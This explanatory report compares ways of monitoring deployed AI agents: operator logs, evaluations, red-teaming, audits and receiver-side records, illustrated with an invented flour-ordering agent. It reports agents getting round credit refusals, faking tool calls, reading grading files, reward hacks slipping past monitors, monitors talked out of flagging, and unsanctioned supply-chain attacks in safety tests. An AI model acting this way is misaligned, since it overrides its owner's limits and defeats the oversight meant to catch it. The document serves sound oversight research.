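# Independent third-party monitoring of deployed AI agents, and how it differs from audit, logging and red-teaming

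## The instruments and the parties involved

In third-party monitoring of AI agents, a body that does not build, run or own the agents observes them continually in real use. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions through tools, with limited supervision of each step. For example, while a chatbot can draft an order for flour, an agent can log in to the supplier's website and buy it. The purchase leaves traces in at least the supplier's systems and those of the company that runs the agent.

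Current practice relies mostly on traces collected by the company running the agent. Figuera (2026) writes in *Notarized Agents* that every commercial product for observing agents collects its data from the agent, from the software that runs it or from a proxy on that company's infrastructure. Figuera calls this arrangement "structurally compromised", because the party under observation also writes the record. Figuera designed a rival scheme, but the claim about where the data comes from is easier to check than that judgment. It raises the question of what a record made at the receiving end would add.

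The question has become more important as agents have gained tools that change things as well as read them. Stein (2026, *How are AI agents used?*) collected 177,436 tools from public servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for programs to offer tools to an agent. A language model sorted them into perception tools, which read data, reasoning tools, which analyse it, and action tools, which modify an external environment, for instance by editing a file or sending an email. Fourteen people each checked 100 tools and agreed with the model's sorting 81% of the time. Action tools made up 27% of downloads in November 2024 and 65% in February 2026.

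It is easy to read too much into those percentages. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) repeats them as a share of the tools agents use, without mentioning that they are based on downloads. Stein counted installations from two package registries, NPM and PyPI, and had such data for only 3,854 of 19,388 servers. One installation counts as one use of every tool on the server, whether or not an agent called them, and tools that run on remote servers may not appear. Stein acknowledges that the data may mostly show what developers are trying out. A tool that edits files on its user's own laptop counts as an action tool but reaches no outside service, so 65% is not the share of agent activity that someone else could have recorded. The upward trend is more informative than the percentages themselves. Browser and computer-control tools, which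 take agents to websites built for people, drove much of the rise. Over roughly the same period, the number of public MCP servers able to make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

### Four parties and one order of flour

An invented case helps distinguish the parties. A bakery subscribes to a stock-keeping service, an agent that checks the inventory each morning and reorders whatever is low. One morning its task is to buy forty sacks of flour. At 09:14 it sends the order through the bakery's main account to the supplier's API, the interface through which programs place orders. The supplier's system rejects the order because the main account has reached its credit limit. At 09:16 the agent places the same order through a second account, which the bakery opened for its catering business, and the supplier's system accepts it.

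The bakery is the owner, the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts. The firm that sells the stock-keeping service is the operator. It runs the agent and controls its runtime, the software that passes the model's output to tools and returns the results to the model. The developer is the company that built the underlying language model. The supplier is the receiver, a term that covers any website, API, tool server, platform or person that an agent's action reaches.

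One company can hold several of these roles. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, give the example of OpenAI, which develops the model behind ChatGPT, hosts it and provides the application. When different companies hold the roles, the information is split between them. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) assumes that it is common for the vendor to host and log the model while the runtime and tools sit on the operator's machines, where neither the vendor nor an outsider trying to trace the agent can see them. In the flour case, the developer may have its model's input and output text, if it kept them, and the operator has the runtime. The supplier has two requests and its replies to them, and the bakery may have only an invoice.

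### What each instrument would hold

An operator log is a record of an agent's activity made inside systems the operator or developer controls. A full log would contain the instruction to buy flour, the refusal, the agent's search for another way to pay, the shared folder where it found the catering password, and the order that followed, all under one session number. It would be the best source for explaining why the agent placed the order. But the operator decides what to log and how long to keep it, and any action the agent took outside the logged path would leave no entry.

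An evaluation tests a system on tasks chosen by the tester. Before launch, an evaluator might have run the agent two hundred times against a mock supplier that refuses orders, and counted the runs in which it tried to use another account. This gives a rate under test conditions, but no record of what happened with Tuesday's order. Such rates are also an imperfect guide to real use. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop point out that connecting a system to new tools can expand its capabilities unpredictably, and the test presumably didn't include the bakery's shared folder.

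Red-teaming is a test in which people or programs deliberately try to make a system fail. A red team might plant the catering password where the agent is sure to find it, add a message that the bakery will close without flour, and see whether the agent uses the password. If it does, the test has shown that the failure is possible, but not how often it occurs in ordinary use.

In an audit, an auditor examines a defined part of a system's or organisation's activity against stated criteria and gives an opinion. Here the auditor might check whether the agent ordered only through accounts its owner had assigned to it during March. The audit covers the 09:16 order if someone recorded it and it is among the records the auditor examines.

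A receiver-side record is the receiver's own record of the agent requests it observed and their results. The supplier's record shows that the main account ordered forty sacks at 09:14 and was refused for credit reasons, and that the catering account ordered forty sacks at 09:16 and was accepted. The operator cannot edit this record, but it doesn't show why the orders were placed and may not show that an agent placed them. Unless both requests carried a common identifier or some other shared mark, the record shows only orders from two accounts, and a person in the catering office might have typed the second.

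| Instrument | Who observes | When | Real or staged activity | Who controls the record | What conclusion it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator log | The operator's or developer's own systems | During use | Real | The operator or developer | What the agent did and in what sequence, so far as the log captured it |
| Evaluation | The tester | Usually before release, sometimes after | Staged | The tester, or whoever commissioned the test | How often the agent behaves a certain way on the chosen tasks |
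| Red-teaming | The attacking team | Before or after release | Staged, with hostile intent | The team, or whoever commissioned it | That a particular failure is possible |
| Audit | The auditor, mostly through other parties' records | At intervals, over a fixed period | Mainly real, sometimes with tests added | The auditor keeps the working papers; others often keep the underlying evidence | Whether a system or organisation met stated criteria |
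| Receiver-side record | The website, API or other service | During use | Real | The receiver | What reached this receiver and how the receiver responded |

Third-party monitoring is an arrangement for using such records, so it has no row of its own. An outside body would keep collecting them as agents work, most naturally from receivers.

Assurance is broader still, covering the evidence and judgement that give someone outside an organisation grounds to rely on a claim about its system. Usage varies. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, treat audit as a large part of assurance, and associate assurance with work that examines processes as well as outcomes, continues throughout the system's life and aims at improvement. The audits that *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) advocates already cover a developer's practices as well as its systems, and require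 deep access to non-public information.

### How an audit uses the other records

The table's rows overlap most at the audit, since an auditor can use both operator logs and receiver-side records as evidence. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, works through such a case. A firm states that a person approves every external email its agent sends. Zhao argues that before anyone can check this claim, it has to specify its policy, its scope, the records that would settle it and who writes each record. The checkable version covers emails with attachments that the agent sent outside the firm in March. Each email must fall within a permission that a signed-in person approved beforehand and that names the recipient and the exact file.

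Three logs bear on the firm's claim. The agent writes one, the authorization server that issues permissions writes another, and the mail gateway that all external email must pass through records deliveries. All three logs agree on one email, which complies. For another, the agent's log records that someone clicked a confirmation in the chat window, but the server never issued a permission. If the server's log is complete, that one email contradicts the firm's claim. In another version of the case, the agent's log has valid signatures and an intact hash chain (each entry includes a digest of the one before, so that later edits show), but it lists three emails when the gateway delivered four.

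Zhao made up these records for teaching and ran no agent, so the case is an argument and not a finding. It distinguishes integrity, whether each entry is genuine, from completeness, whether the records include every relevant event. In one possible history of March, the agent did exactly what its log lists. In another, it also sent a forbidden email and left it out of the log. The log is identical in both, so any rule based only on the log must give the same verdict in both. If that verdict is that the claim of no violations is "supported", it is false in the second history. Signatures do not help, because the omitted entry was never there to sign. A single authenticated violation, however, is enough to refute the claim.

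The flour case has the same asymmetry. The supplier's entry for 09:16 refutes the claim that the agent orders only through the main account, if something ties that entry to the agent. To support the claim for the whole of March, an auditor would need evidence covering every place where the agent could have bought anything, and this record covers only one supplier.

Zhao's mail gateway also belongs to the firm, whose IT department exports the gateway's log. The gateway is independent of the agent and the team that runs it, which is enough for Zhao's purpose. But anyone outside the firm who relies on the log still has to trust the firm, which is unnecessary with a supplier's record.

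### Where independence can enter

"Independent" can describe who observes the action, who keeps the record or who interprets it, and monitoring can easily be independent in one of these respects but not another. Suppose the supplier records both orders and sends the entries to the operator, which stores the only copy and later shows it to an auditor. The observation is independent, but the operator controls the record. If an outside auditor reads only the operator's log, the interpretation is independent but still depends on what the operator observed and chose to keep. Figuera's proposal assigns each job to a different party. The receiving service signs a receipt of what it observed, a public log stores the receipt, and the agent's owner reads it.

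Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, break down independence differently for audits. They grade who controls the auditor, whether the auditor and the audited system share components such as a model family, and who could have altered the evidence. They start from the objection that professional codes treat independence as a yes-or-no property of people and money, so an auditor can pass that test and still depend on records that the audited company generated. This objection also applies to monitoring.

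Kim and colleagues use "third party" to mean people outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system, so another department of the same company might qualify. The definition at the start of this section is stricter because it requires a body that neither builds, runs nor owns the agent.

A party that is independent of the operator can also have its own stake in the record. The flour supplier wants to be paid, and it may be reluctant to document that its credit check failed to connect two accounts of the same customer. Figuera's security analysis accordingly assumes that at least one of the services an agent calls is honest; if all of them collude with the operator, the scheme cannot detect what they invent together. For a receiver's record to be neutral, it must therefore be kept where the receiver cannot quietly revise it, or there must be other records to compare it with.

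### From visibility to third-party monitoring

Much of this thinking goes back to *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), which assessed agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs as ways to learn who uses agents, where, why and how. The paper uses "deployer" for the company that runs an agent and serves it to users, which corresponds closely to operator. Its "tool or service provider" is a kind of receiver.

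An agent identifier marks a request or other output as coming from an agent, and may specify which one. If both flour orders had carried the same identifier, the supplier could have connected them at once. The measure depends on the operator attaching the identifier, though a bank or a supplier can refuse requests that arrive without one. Chan and colleagues concede that an agent can get around this by using the ordinary website, as a person would, instead of the API.

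Real-time monitoring analyses activity as it happens, so that a person or an automated system can flag or stop it, and it does not require a stored log. The operator can monitor everything that passes in and out of the agent. A receiver, such as a supplier, can monitor only its own traffic, but that would still let it hold an order that repeats one it refused two minutes earlier. Activity logs, which record selected inputs and outputs for later study, can also be kept at both ends. Chan and colleagues expect the operator's log to be better for understanding how a tool affects the agent's overall behaviour, and the receiver's log to be better for understanding the impact of the tool itself. A receiver can therefore monitor and log without the operator's cooperation, but it sees much less of the agent's activity.

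The proposal nevertheless relied on operators, because they can see nearly all of an agent's inputs and outputs. Chan's plain summary, also titled *Visibility into AI Agents*, presents all three measures as steps for deployers, but acknowledges that people can run agents on their own or rented hardware and that some of them will not monitor themselves. Receivers serve mainly as a remedy for that case. The paper also does not recommend immediate adoption. If agents act for people across many activities, information about an agent may amount to information about its user, whether it is in a supplier's log or an operator's.

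As of October 2026, third-party agent monitoring is not a settled instrument. The evidence for this is indirect but consistent. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop found in 2024 that outside researchers studying AI systems in use often have only public sources. *Challenges to the monitoring of deployed AI systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports repeated calls from practitioners for guidance on monitoring methods. It draws on a literature review and three workshops that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards institute NIST, held in 2025. Srikumar and Nguyen see no mature infrastructure even for companies that want to monitor their own agents at scale, and no shared format specifying what a trace of an agent's activity should contain. Zhao compared current drafts from several standards bodies and found requirements for what systems should record, but nothing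 on which records would settle a particular claim.

Services keep logs of the requests they receive, and Figuera and others have specified formats for signed receipts. A standing body that collects such records from many receivers and examines them together is still only a suggestion. Better formats will not give services a reason to take part, and Figuera acknowledges that services today have no reason to issue receipts. The supplier logs orders to bill for them and to catch fraud, and it would want another reason to share that log with anyone else.

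## What operators' own logs and monitors show

An operator can record its own agent without anyone's cooperation, because everything the agent reads and does passes through the runtime. For the flour order, the stock-keeping firm could save the bakery's instructions, its own instructions to the model, and the model's outputs. With some models, those outputs include a reasoning trace, text in which the model works through a problem before acting. The firm could also save each tool call (a structured request, such as an order through a named account) and its result, along with system-level events, such as the programs the agent started, the files those programs opened and the servers they contacted.

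Only the operator's side has the agent's instructions and reasoning, which are needed to tell whether the second order was misconduct. If the bakery had told the agent to use any account with credit left, the agent was following instructions when it placed the 09:16 order. A reasoning trace could also show whether the order was a deliberate workaround or a mix-up between two saved passwords.

Access to agents' reasoning also helps automated monitors. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that it raised the average share of misbehaviour they caught from 52% to 80%. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), which cites this result, argues for placing outside evaluators inside AI companies and collects much of the published evidence on how the companies monitor their own agents.

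A trace contains only the reasoning a model writes down, which may not reflect what led to the action. Training can make this worse. If reinforcement learning rewards a model partly for its reasoning, the model can learn to write reasoning that scores well and reveals less. A technical error at Anthropic exposed about 8% of its models' reasoning to the reward function, affecting Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argues that the error significantly weakens the case for treating those traces as a guide to intended misbehaviour. Newer models may also rely less on written reasoning. Charnock and colleagues cite tests in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was substantially better than GPT-5.6 at completing tasks without written reasoning, and better at controlling what it wrote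 when it did reason.

*AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) notes that some model providers return the reasoning in encrypted form, so an operator that is not also the developer has a log of the agent's actions but cannot read the reasoning behind them.

### Recording beneath the agent

Agent software usually saves its activity as a trajectory, a sequence of thoughts, actions and results. The smallest entry in a trajectory is one action, so the trajectory can omit much of what happens within that action. For example, if an agent runs a helper script that reads the private keys on a computer and uploads them, the trajectory contains the command that started the script, but not the files the script read or the server it contacted.

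AgentSpy runs the agent in an isolated virtual machine and logs the network traffic and system calls of the agent and every process it starts. System calls are requests a program makes to the operating system, such as to open a file or start another program. One analysis checks whether the agent met its obligations, such as following the guidance supplied with a task, and gives a score after the run. Another checks for prohibited actions, such as reading a private key, and a single system call can be enough to trigger an alert.

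Bühler and colleagues ran 77 benchmark tasks with three models, repeating each task three times. They summarised each run by the commands it executed, the files it used and the hosts it contacted. In 92.2% of comparisons, the summaries were more alike within a set of runs of one task than within a set that included a run of another task, which suggests that they capture something about behaviour. The summaries also showed differences that the benchmark's tests had missed. Among tasks where all three runs passed those tests, the agent did things unrelated to the task in 18% of cases, read the benchmark's grading files in 7%, and did not use the supplied guidance in 17%.

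One run shows how an agent can pass without the guidance. The task was to find fabricated entries in a bibliography, and the guidance was to look up each entry in scholarly databases. The lookups failed or returned only loose matches, but the agent named three entries whose identifiers looked fake and passed all nine tests.

To test security, the team planted attacks in skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that an agent can load. General-purpose rules flagged four of the five categories of attack and raised no false alarms in 50 runs. The recording caused no statistically significant slowdown.

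The percentages come from benchmark tasks in a prepared environment, so they are weak evidence of how often agents at work do the same things. The method removes the need to rely on the agent's account of itself, but anyone checking the agent would still rely on the operator, who would run the recorder and keep its output. The recording also covers only what happens on the machine, so it could show that the stock-keeping agent contacted the supplier's server twice, but not what the supplier's systems did with the orders.

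### From the log to an alert

People cannot read all of this material, so operators have software read it first. The system has to identify traffic from the agents it is supposed to watch. Routing rules then send that traffic to a monitor, often another language model, which reads the transcript and flags anything that looks harmful. More filters may discard some flags or summarise them before a person sees them. In the flour case, a monitor with access to the whole session could flag that an order refused on one account had gone through on another.

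Much monitoring happens after an agent has acted, when it may be too late to undo the action. A control that must approve each tool call can act sooner. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) describe one such control, Aegis, which some of them built. Aegis intercepts each call before it runs, scans the contents for signs of risk and applies the operator's rules. It then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to decide. In tests, Aegis blocked all 48 prepared attacks and wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. It added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds over 1,000 calls, while a model typically takes one to thirty seconds to respond.

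If a monitor wrongly flagged 1.2% of harmless calls, an operator whose agents made a million such calls a day would get about 12,000 false alarms daily, far more than a small team could examine. Raising the threshold or adding filters reduces that number but may also discard real cases. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic has acknowledged that it has not extensively evaluated the summarising and human-review stages of its monitoring. It also sometimes changes its filters without measuring how many real problems the new version misses.

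### What the coverage figures count

OpenAI reported that less than 0.1% of traffic escaped monitoring, and Anthropic reported that its monitoring reliably detected about 90% of known reward hacks. The first figure measures coverage and the second measures detection, and neither includes agents that customers run.

The OpenAI figure measures coverage, meaning whether a monitor read the traffic at all. Charnock and colleagues take it from OpenAI's 2026 post *How we monitor internal coding agents for misalignment*, whose title suggests that it covers only the coding agents OpenAI's own staff use. They do not specify whether the figure counts sessions, messages or something else. They use it to illustrate that high coverage in one category can coexist with gaps in others. For instance, OpenAI's reasoning monitors did not run on the cybersecurity evaluations from which its agents broke into the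 AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring requirements to training and evaluations in which sufficiently capable models use tools.

Anthropic's 90% figure measures accuracy and comes from training. A reward hack is a way for a model to get a high score without doing the task as intended. Anthropic tested its monitor on hacks the company already knew about, so the figure excludes any that nobody had noticed. One hack that got through was a wrong answer stated so confidently that the model grading it accepted it. The original source is Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on Claude Mythos Preview. According to a correction dated three days after publication, the test covered only one key component of the monitoring system.

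Anthropic also ran a harder test, in which a model repeatedly rewrote detected hacks while reading the monitor's reasoning about each attempt. About 40% of the hacks then fell below the severity threshold. Anthropic considers this test unrealistically adversarial, and an agent would rarely see its monitor's reasoning. Still, the result suggests that the 90% figure depends on the model not trying to avoid detection.

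Outsiders have had few chances to check such claims. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks inside Anthropic attacking part of its agent monitoring, and found that the monitors did not cover traffic outside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They also missed every call by subagents, the helper agents that a main agent starts. Changing one setting on a machine made agent traffic register as something else, so it was much less likely to be monitored. Simple attempts to talk the monitor out of raising a flag worked reliably, even after a warning about the trick. Anthropic fixed the subagent bug within a day of its discovery. An operator's own coverage figure may not reveal such a bug, because traffic that the system fails to recognise can be missing from the count as well as from the monitoring.

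A monitor that works correctly can still give wrong results, because the transcripts it reads may be incomplete or false. METR and Redwood Research, investigating the Hugging Face break-in, estimated that about 10% of agent activity was missing because of container resets and early terminations. About 7% of the transcripts they reviewed showed signs that agents had faked tool calls, leaving a record of commands and outputs that didn't match what they had done.

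Cost explains some of the gaps. Charnock and colleagues describe developers using cheap monitors on most traffic and reserving stronger ones for what they judge to be risky, because running the best monitor on everything would be very expensive. An agent whose activity the routing rules classify as low-risk therefore gets the weaker check. Storage also costs money, especially for system-level events, since a single command can generate thousands of entries. An operator can save space by storing digests instead of full content, but a digest can only confirm content that someone still has. Analyzing records is expensive too. METR and Redwood Research spent roughly $400,000 on AI-assisted analysis of about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries.

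### Whether a log can settle a question

A complete log can still lack a detail that an auditor needs. Nian and colleagues define a defensible audit verdict as V = (s, c, ν, r, σ), where s is the action, c is its context, ν is the judgment on whether it complied with a stated policy, r is the responsible party, and σ is the protection against changes to the record. Each of these five parts places a different requirement on the log.

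| Requirement | Question for the auditor | What to measure | In the flour case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | Share of relevant actions in the record, and share of needed details for each | Both orders, with the account used for each |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Share of the run's phases recorded, such as retries and approvals | The refusal before the second order |
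| Policy checkability | Did it comply? | Share of rules that the record can decide | Whether the bakery had approved the catering account |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | Share of actions with a full chain from user to final service | The bakery's request, the agent, and any subagent |
| Evidence integrity | Can anyone trust the record? | Strength of protection against changes | Whether the firm could quietly edit the 09:16 entry |

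The most useful result concerns policy checkability. A log can show that the agent complied with a rule, show that it violated the rule, or leave the question undecided. If a field needed to check the rule is missing from every relevant entry, the question is undecidable, however many entries the log contains. For example, a year of flour orders logged without account names cannot show whether the agent kept to the main account. The proof is trivial, as Nian and colleagues acknowledge, but the result means that when operators choose which fields to save, they also decide which rules anyone can check later.

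The integrity scale has four levels. At the lowest, anyone with access can change an entry undetected. The higher levels are, in order, append-only records (which do not allow deletion or reordering), hash chains, and signed records that a third party can verify. Aegis reaches the top level. Even at that level, an operator that controls its own signing key can rewrite an entry and sign the new version. Similarly, an operator that holds an entire hash chain can recompute it from the point of the change. Outsiders would notice only if they had kept a copy or digest of the earlier record.

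The paper turns the five requirements into an Auditability Card, a short disclosure that could accompany an agent system. Its six questions cover which actions the system records, which phases of a run it covers, which policies can be checked against the record, how far the record traces responsibility, what protects it, and what happens when logs are missing. According to the sample card for Aegis, the record traces responsibility only partly, because it identifies the immediate caller but not always who delegated the task. Aegis is also listed as having no built-in recovery for missing logs and depending on external evidence.

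The evidence behind the proposed framework is limited. A scan of six open-source agent projects found 617 security problems, 64% of them in a category for tool misuse, mostly functions that accept unchecked input from the model. These problems are only indirect evidence about logging. All the tools tested came from the paper's own team, the attack tests were small, and nobody has yet used the card's five requirements to fully audit a working system. The paper also gives no guidance on what score would be sufficient for each requirement.

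### Missing and scattered logs

Records often go missing by accident. An agent's output may end up in an email or a ticketing system that strips out the details of how the agent produced it. In other cases, such as the flour case, several companies each hold part of the trace. Nian and colleagues list as an open problem how these companies could reach a joint verdict without one of them holding the whole trace.

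Implicit execution tracing is a method for estimating which agent wrote which part of a text. While each agent writes, the system slightly shifts the agent's choice of words according to a secret key. An auditor who has the register of keys can later analyse the finished text to make the estimate. In tests on groups of four to six agents arranged in chains, stars and trees, the method assigned 82 to 87% of tokens (words or parts of words) to the right agent. The recovered segments overlapped the true ones by 81 to 84%, and the recovered order of the agents' contributions scored between 0.91 and 0.95 on a similarity measure.

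Results were much worse in a separate test that removed all agent identifiers. Accuracy in identifying the right agent fell to between 21.5 and 24.5%, while other methods scored 0 to 4.2%. Picking at random from four to six agents would be right 17 to 25% of the time. The other methods' near-zero scores suggest that the measure requires more than a single guess, but accuracy below 25% is hardly enough to assign blame.

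"Recovery" also overstates what the method does, since the operator has to build in the signal before anything goes wrong. The method can recover the authorship of text, but it cannot recover tool calls, check whether an action complied with a policy, or repair an altered record. An order for forty sacks of flour, for example, contains very little text in which to hide a signal. If the operator's log of that order were gone, the supplier's copy would be far better evidence of the order than any signal in its text.

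### What official guidance and EU law add

The NIST report AI 800-4, by Rao and colleagues, defines monitoring as any measurement of a system after it has gone into at least partial operation, which covers much more than catching misbehaviour. It divides monitoring into six categories. Functionality monitoring checks whether the system still works as intended, operational monitoring checks whether the service stays up, and human factors monitoring checks whether people can understand the system and get good results from it. Security monitoring looks for attacks and misuse, compliance monitoring for breaches of rules, and large-scale impacts monitoring for effects on human flourishing. A stock-keeping firm's log would be useful for functionality and operational monitoring but would reveal almost nothing about large-scale impacts.

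Two reviewers sorted excerpts from 87 papers and comments from the 2025 workshops into these categories and a catalogue of difficulties. The difficulties include logging across distributed infrastructure, identifying deceptive behaviour, and a lack of shared information about incidents. The report leaves open who should monitor, what they should monitor and how often. Rao and colleagues collected what practitioners find difficult, so their report cannot show how common each problem is. It also imposes no duties on operators.

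The EU AI Act imposes logging duties only on systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in recruitment. An agent that reorders flour would probably fall outside that class. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These records must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring by the provider (the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name) and the deployer (the organisation that uses it). The Act sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, including the times of each use and the people who verified a match. For other high-risk systems it does not specify fields such as tool calls, results or reasoning, so a compliant log could still lack the information needed to tell whether the system followed an important rule.

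Article 26 requires deployers to monitor the system according to its instructions, to report serious incidents, and to keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months. If the bakery used a similar agent to screen job applicants, it would be the deployer, but it might control no logs because the vendor ran everything. Article 19 places a matching duty on the vendor, as provider, to keep the logs that it controls. Neither article requires signatures, hash chains or a copy held by someone else.

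Under Article 72, a provider must have a plan for monitoring its system after sale, and must actively collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its life. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law in force since July 2026 has postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 72 allows the provider to use data from deployers and other sources, which could include the websites and services an agent contacts, but does not require the provider to ask them for it.

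## What evaluation and red-teaming show about deployed behaviour

An operator's log covers only the situations its agent encounters. If the flour supplier refuses the bakery's orders twice a year, the operator can see how the agent responds to a refusal only twice a year. An evaluator with a mock supplier can stage two hundred refusals in an afternoon, and nobody loses money if the agent uses the wrong account.

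OpenAI ran a similar test on GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. The company's safety testing report, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), describes runs set in various workplaces that began just after the model had hit a barrier, such as an access error. Astra tried to get around the barrier in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Logs from real use rarely allow such a direct comparison, because customers may give a newer model harder work or wider permissions.

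Even when models are given the same tasks, small differences in their results can be due to chance. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, counted how often five models broke the rules of its cybersecurity challenges. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, which cheated in 67 of 475 runs. Chance could move a rate based on 475 runs by about three percentage points either way, so the test gives little reason to rank GPT-5.4 below GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated in 12.6% of runs.

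Staged tests can also measure dangerous abilities without putting a real victim at risk. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a simulated company network that GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra compromised in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no human defenders were on duty, and a router error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The result is a warning about what the models can do, but it doesn't measure how often they would do it unasked.

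Red-teaming results depend on how hard the attackers try. Gray Swan, a company that builds red-teaming tools, tested Astra with 1,810 selected attacks that hide malicious instructions in material an agent reads. OpenAI reports an estimated 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed against Astra, compared with 27.0% for Sol. These figures can't be used to predict how often websites will hijack agents in ordinary use, because that also depends on how many websites carry such instructions.

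*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) argues that AI red teams concentrate on flaws in models and neglect the systems around them. For example, a red team might get the stock-keeping model to use the catering password but not ask why the agent could open the folder containing it.

### AISI's simulated attacks

AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release and published the results on 28 September 2026. The test measured how often the model attempted a supply-chain attack that nobody had requested. Such an attack tampers with software that other systems depend on to reach those systems. AISI based the test on incidents in which agents under evaluation had acted against real organisations, as happened in 10 of 122 runs of AISI's challenge.

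Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) had a model write 100 scenarios for *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*. Each scenario set a difficult cybersecurity challenge with a list of permitted targets, and internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Most runs began with a summary of a long session in which every attempt had failed. The tested model could not reach anything outside the simulation. Another model, usually Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, invented the result of each command and could rewind the simulation to correct its own mistakes.

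The team ran each scenario five times, with a limit of 200 turns, and set Astra to its highest reasoning effort. They switched off the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block harmful cyber activity, to see what the model would do without them.

Astra attempted to insert harmful code into an outside open-source project in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Souly and colleagues report the same rates as whole numbers. GPT-5.5 made no such attempts, but it was tested on fewer scenarios. The rates include attempts that the project's simulated maintainer rejected. They might have been higher with a larger budget, since some runs ended while the model was still preparing.

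The team then took the ten scenarios that had most often led Astra out of scope in early testing and added one sentence to the instructions, saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. Attempts fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. Because the rest of the set-up stayed the same, the drop is good evidence that looser wording allowed many of the attacks. An operator could use that finding at once, although the four remaining attempts suggest that clear instructions are not enough. The same finding would be hard to get from logs, where instructions, tasks and users all vary together.

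In the ten scenarios with the original wording, Astra asked for permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs. The only reply it could receive was an automated message telling it to proceed using its best judgement. It treated this message as permission in 44% of runs, sometimes after noting that no person had written it. An operator whose agents run unattended might send a similar message, but an operator with staff available could refuse the request.

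### From a test rate to a deployment rate

The 29.2% is not the share of Astra's ordinary work in which it attacks outside projects. How often an agent misbehaves in use depends on how often it meets each kind of situation and on what it does there:

rate in use = sum over situations of (share of actions in that situation × chance of misbehaviour in it)

A test estimates the chance of misbehaviour in the situations the tester chose, but not how common those situations are. Suppose the flour supplier refuses one order in 10,000 and the agent tries to get around 19% of refusals. That makes 19 attempted workarounds per million orders. If the supplier refuses one order in 100, the same agent makes 1,900 attempts. AISI had asked for scenarios likely to elicit the behaviour, so the scenarios were probably far from typical of the model's work.

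Results for the same two models vary greatly from one test to another:

| Test | What the testers counted | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's simulation | Attempted attacks on an outside project | 29.2% of runs | 6.3% of runs |
| OpenAI's decoy test | Attacks on the test's own infrastructure | 0% of runs | 55.4% of runs |
| OpenAI's workplace test, no confirmation policy | Unauthorised transactions | 6.8% | 38.0% |
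| The same test with the policy | Unauthorised transactions | 4.3% | 7.4% |
| OpenAI's simulation of internal coding work | Flags for more serious misbehaviour | 34 in 54,218 tasks | 73 in 54,218 tasks |

The models rank in opposite orders on the first two tests. Both tests used hard cybersecurity challenges with safeguards off, and both offered a tempting route outside the assigned task. In OpenAI's test, the route was a second answer planted in the software around the challenge, while in AISI's it led through the internet. Someone who saw only OpenAI's test would have concluded that Astra had stopped going out of bounds. OpenAI cautions that a zero on its test does not establish that the model would respect every boundary in real use.

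The gap between the models in the workplace test also depended on a safeguard, the confirmation policy, which tells the model when to stop and ask the user, for instance before a purchase. The gap was 31 percentage points without the policy and three with it. Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, explains that evaluators may relax controls to observe behaviour those controls would suppress. This makes sense for studying a model, but the figures with the policy are more relevant to a bakery because OpenAI applies it to users by default.

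The test in the last row comes closest to ordinary work. OpenAI simulated Astra's use in Codex, its coding agent, on tasks from its own staff, and a second model looked for misbehaviour in Astra's written reasoning. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports 34 flags for Astra, which comes to about six per 10,000 tasks. The flags cover several kinds of misbehaviour, so this rate does not measure the same thing as AISI's, and it leaves out anything the second model missed. OpenAI also warns that its internal traffic differs from customer use.

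Tests can still support some general conclusions. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that it is very hard to make results informative beyond the settings tested. But he sees fairly strong evidence that when current models game their tasks, they are not pursuing a long-term goal beyond the task.

### When a model recognises the test

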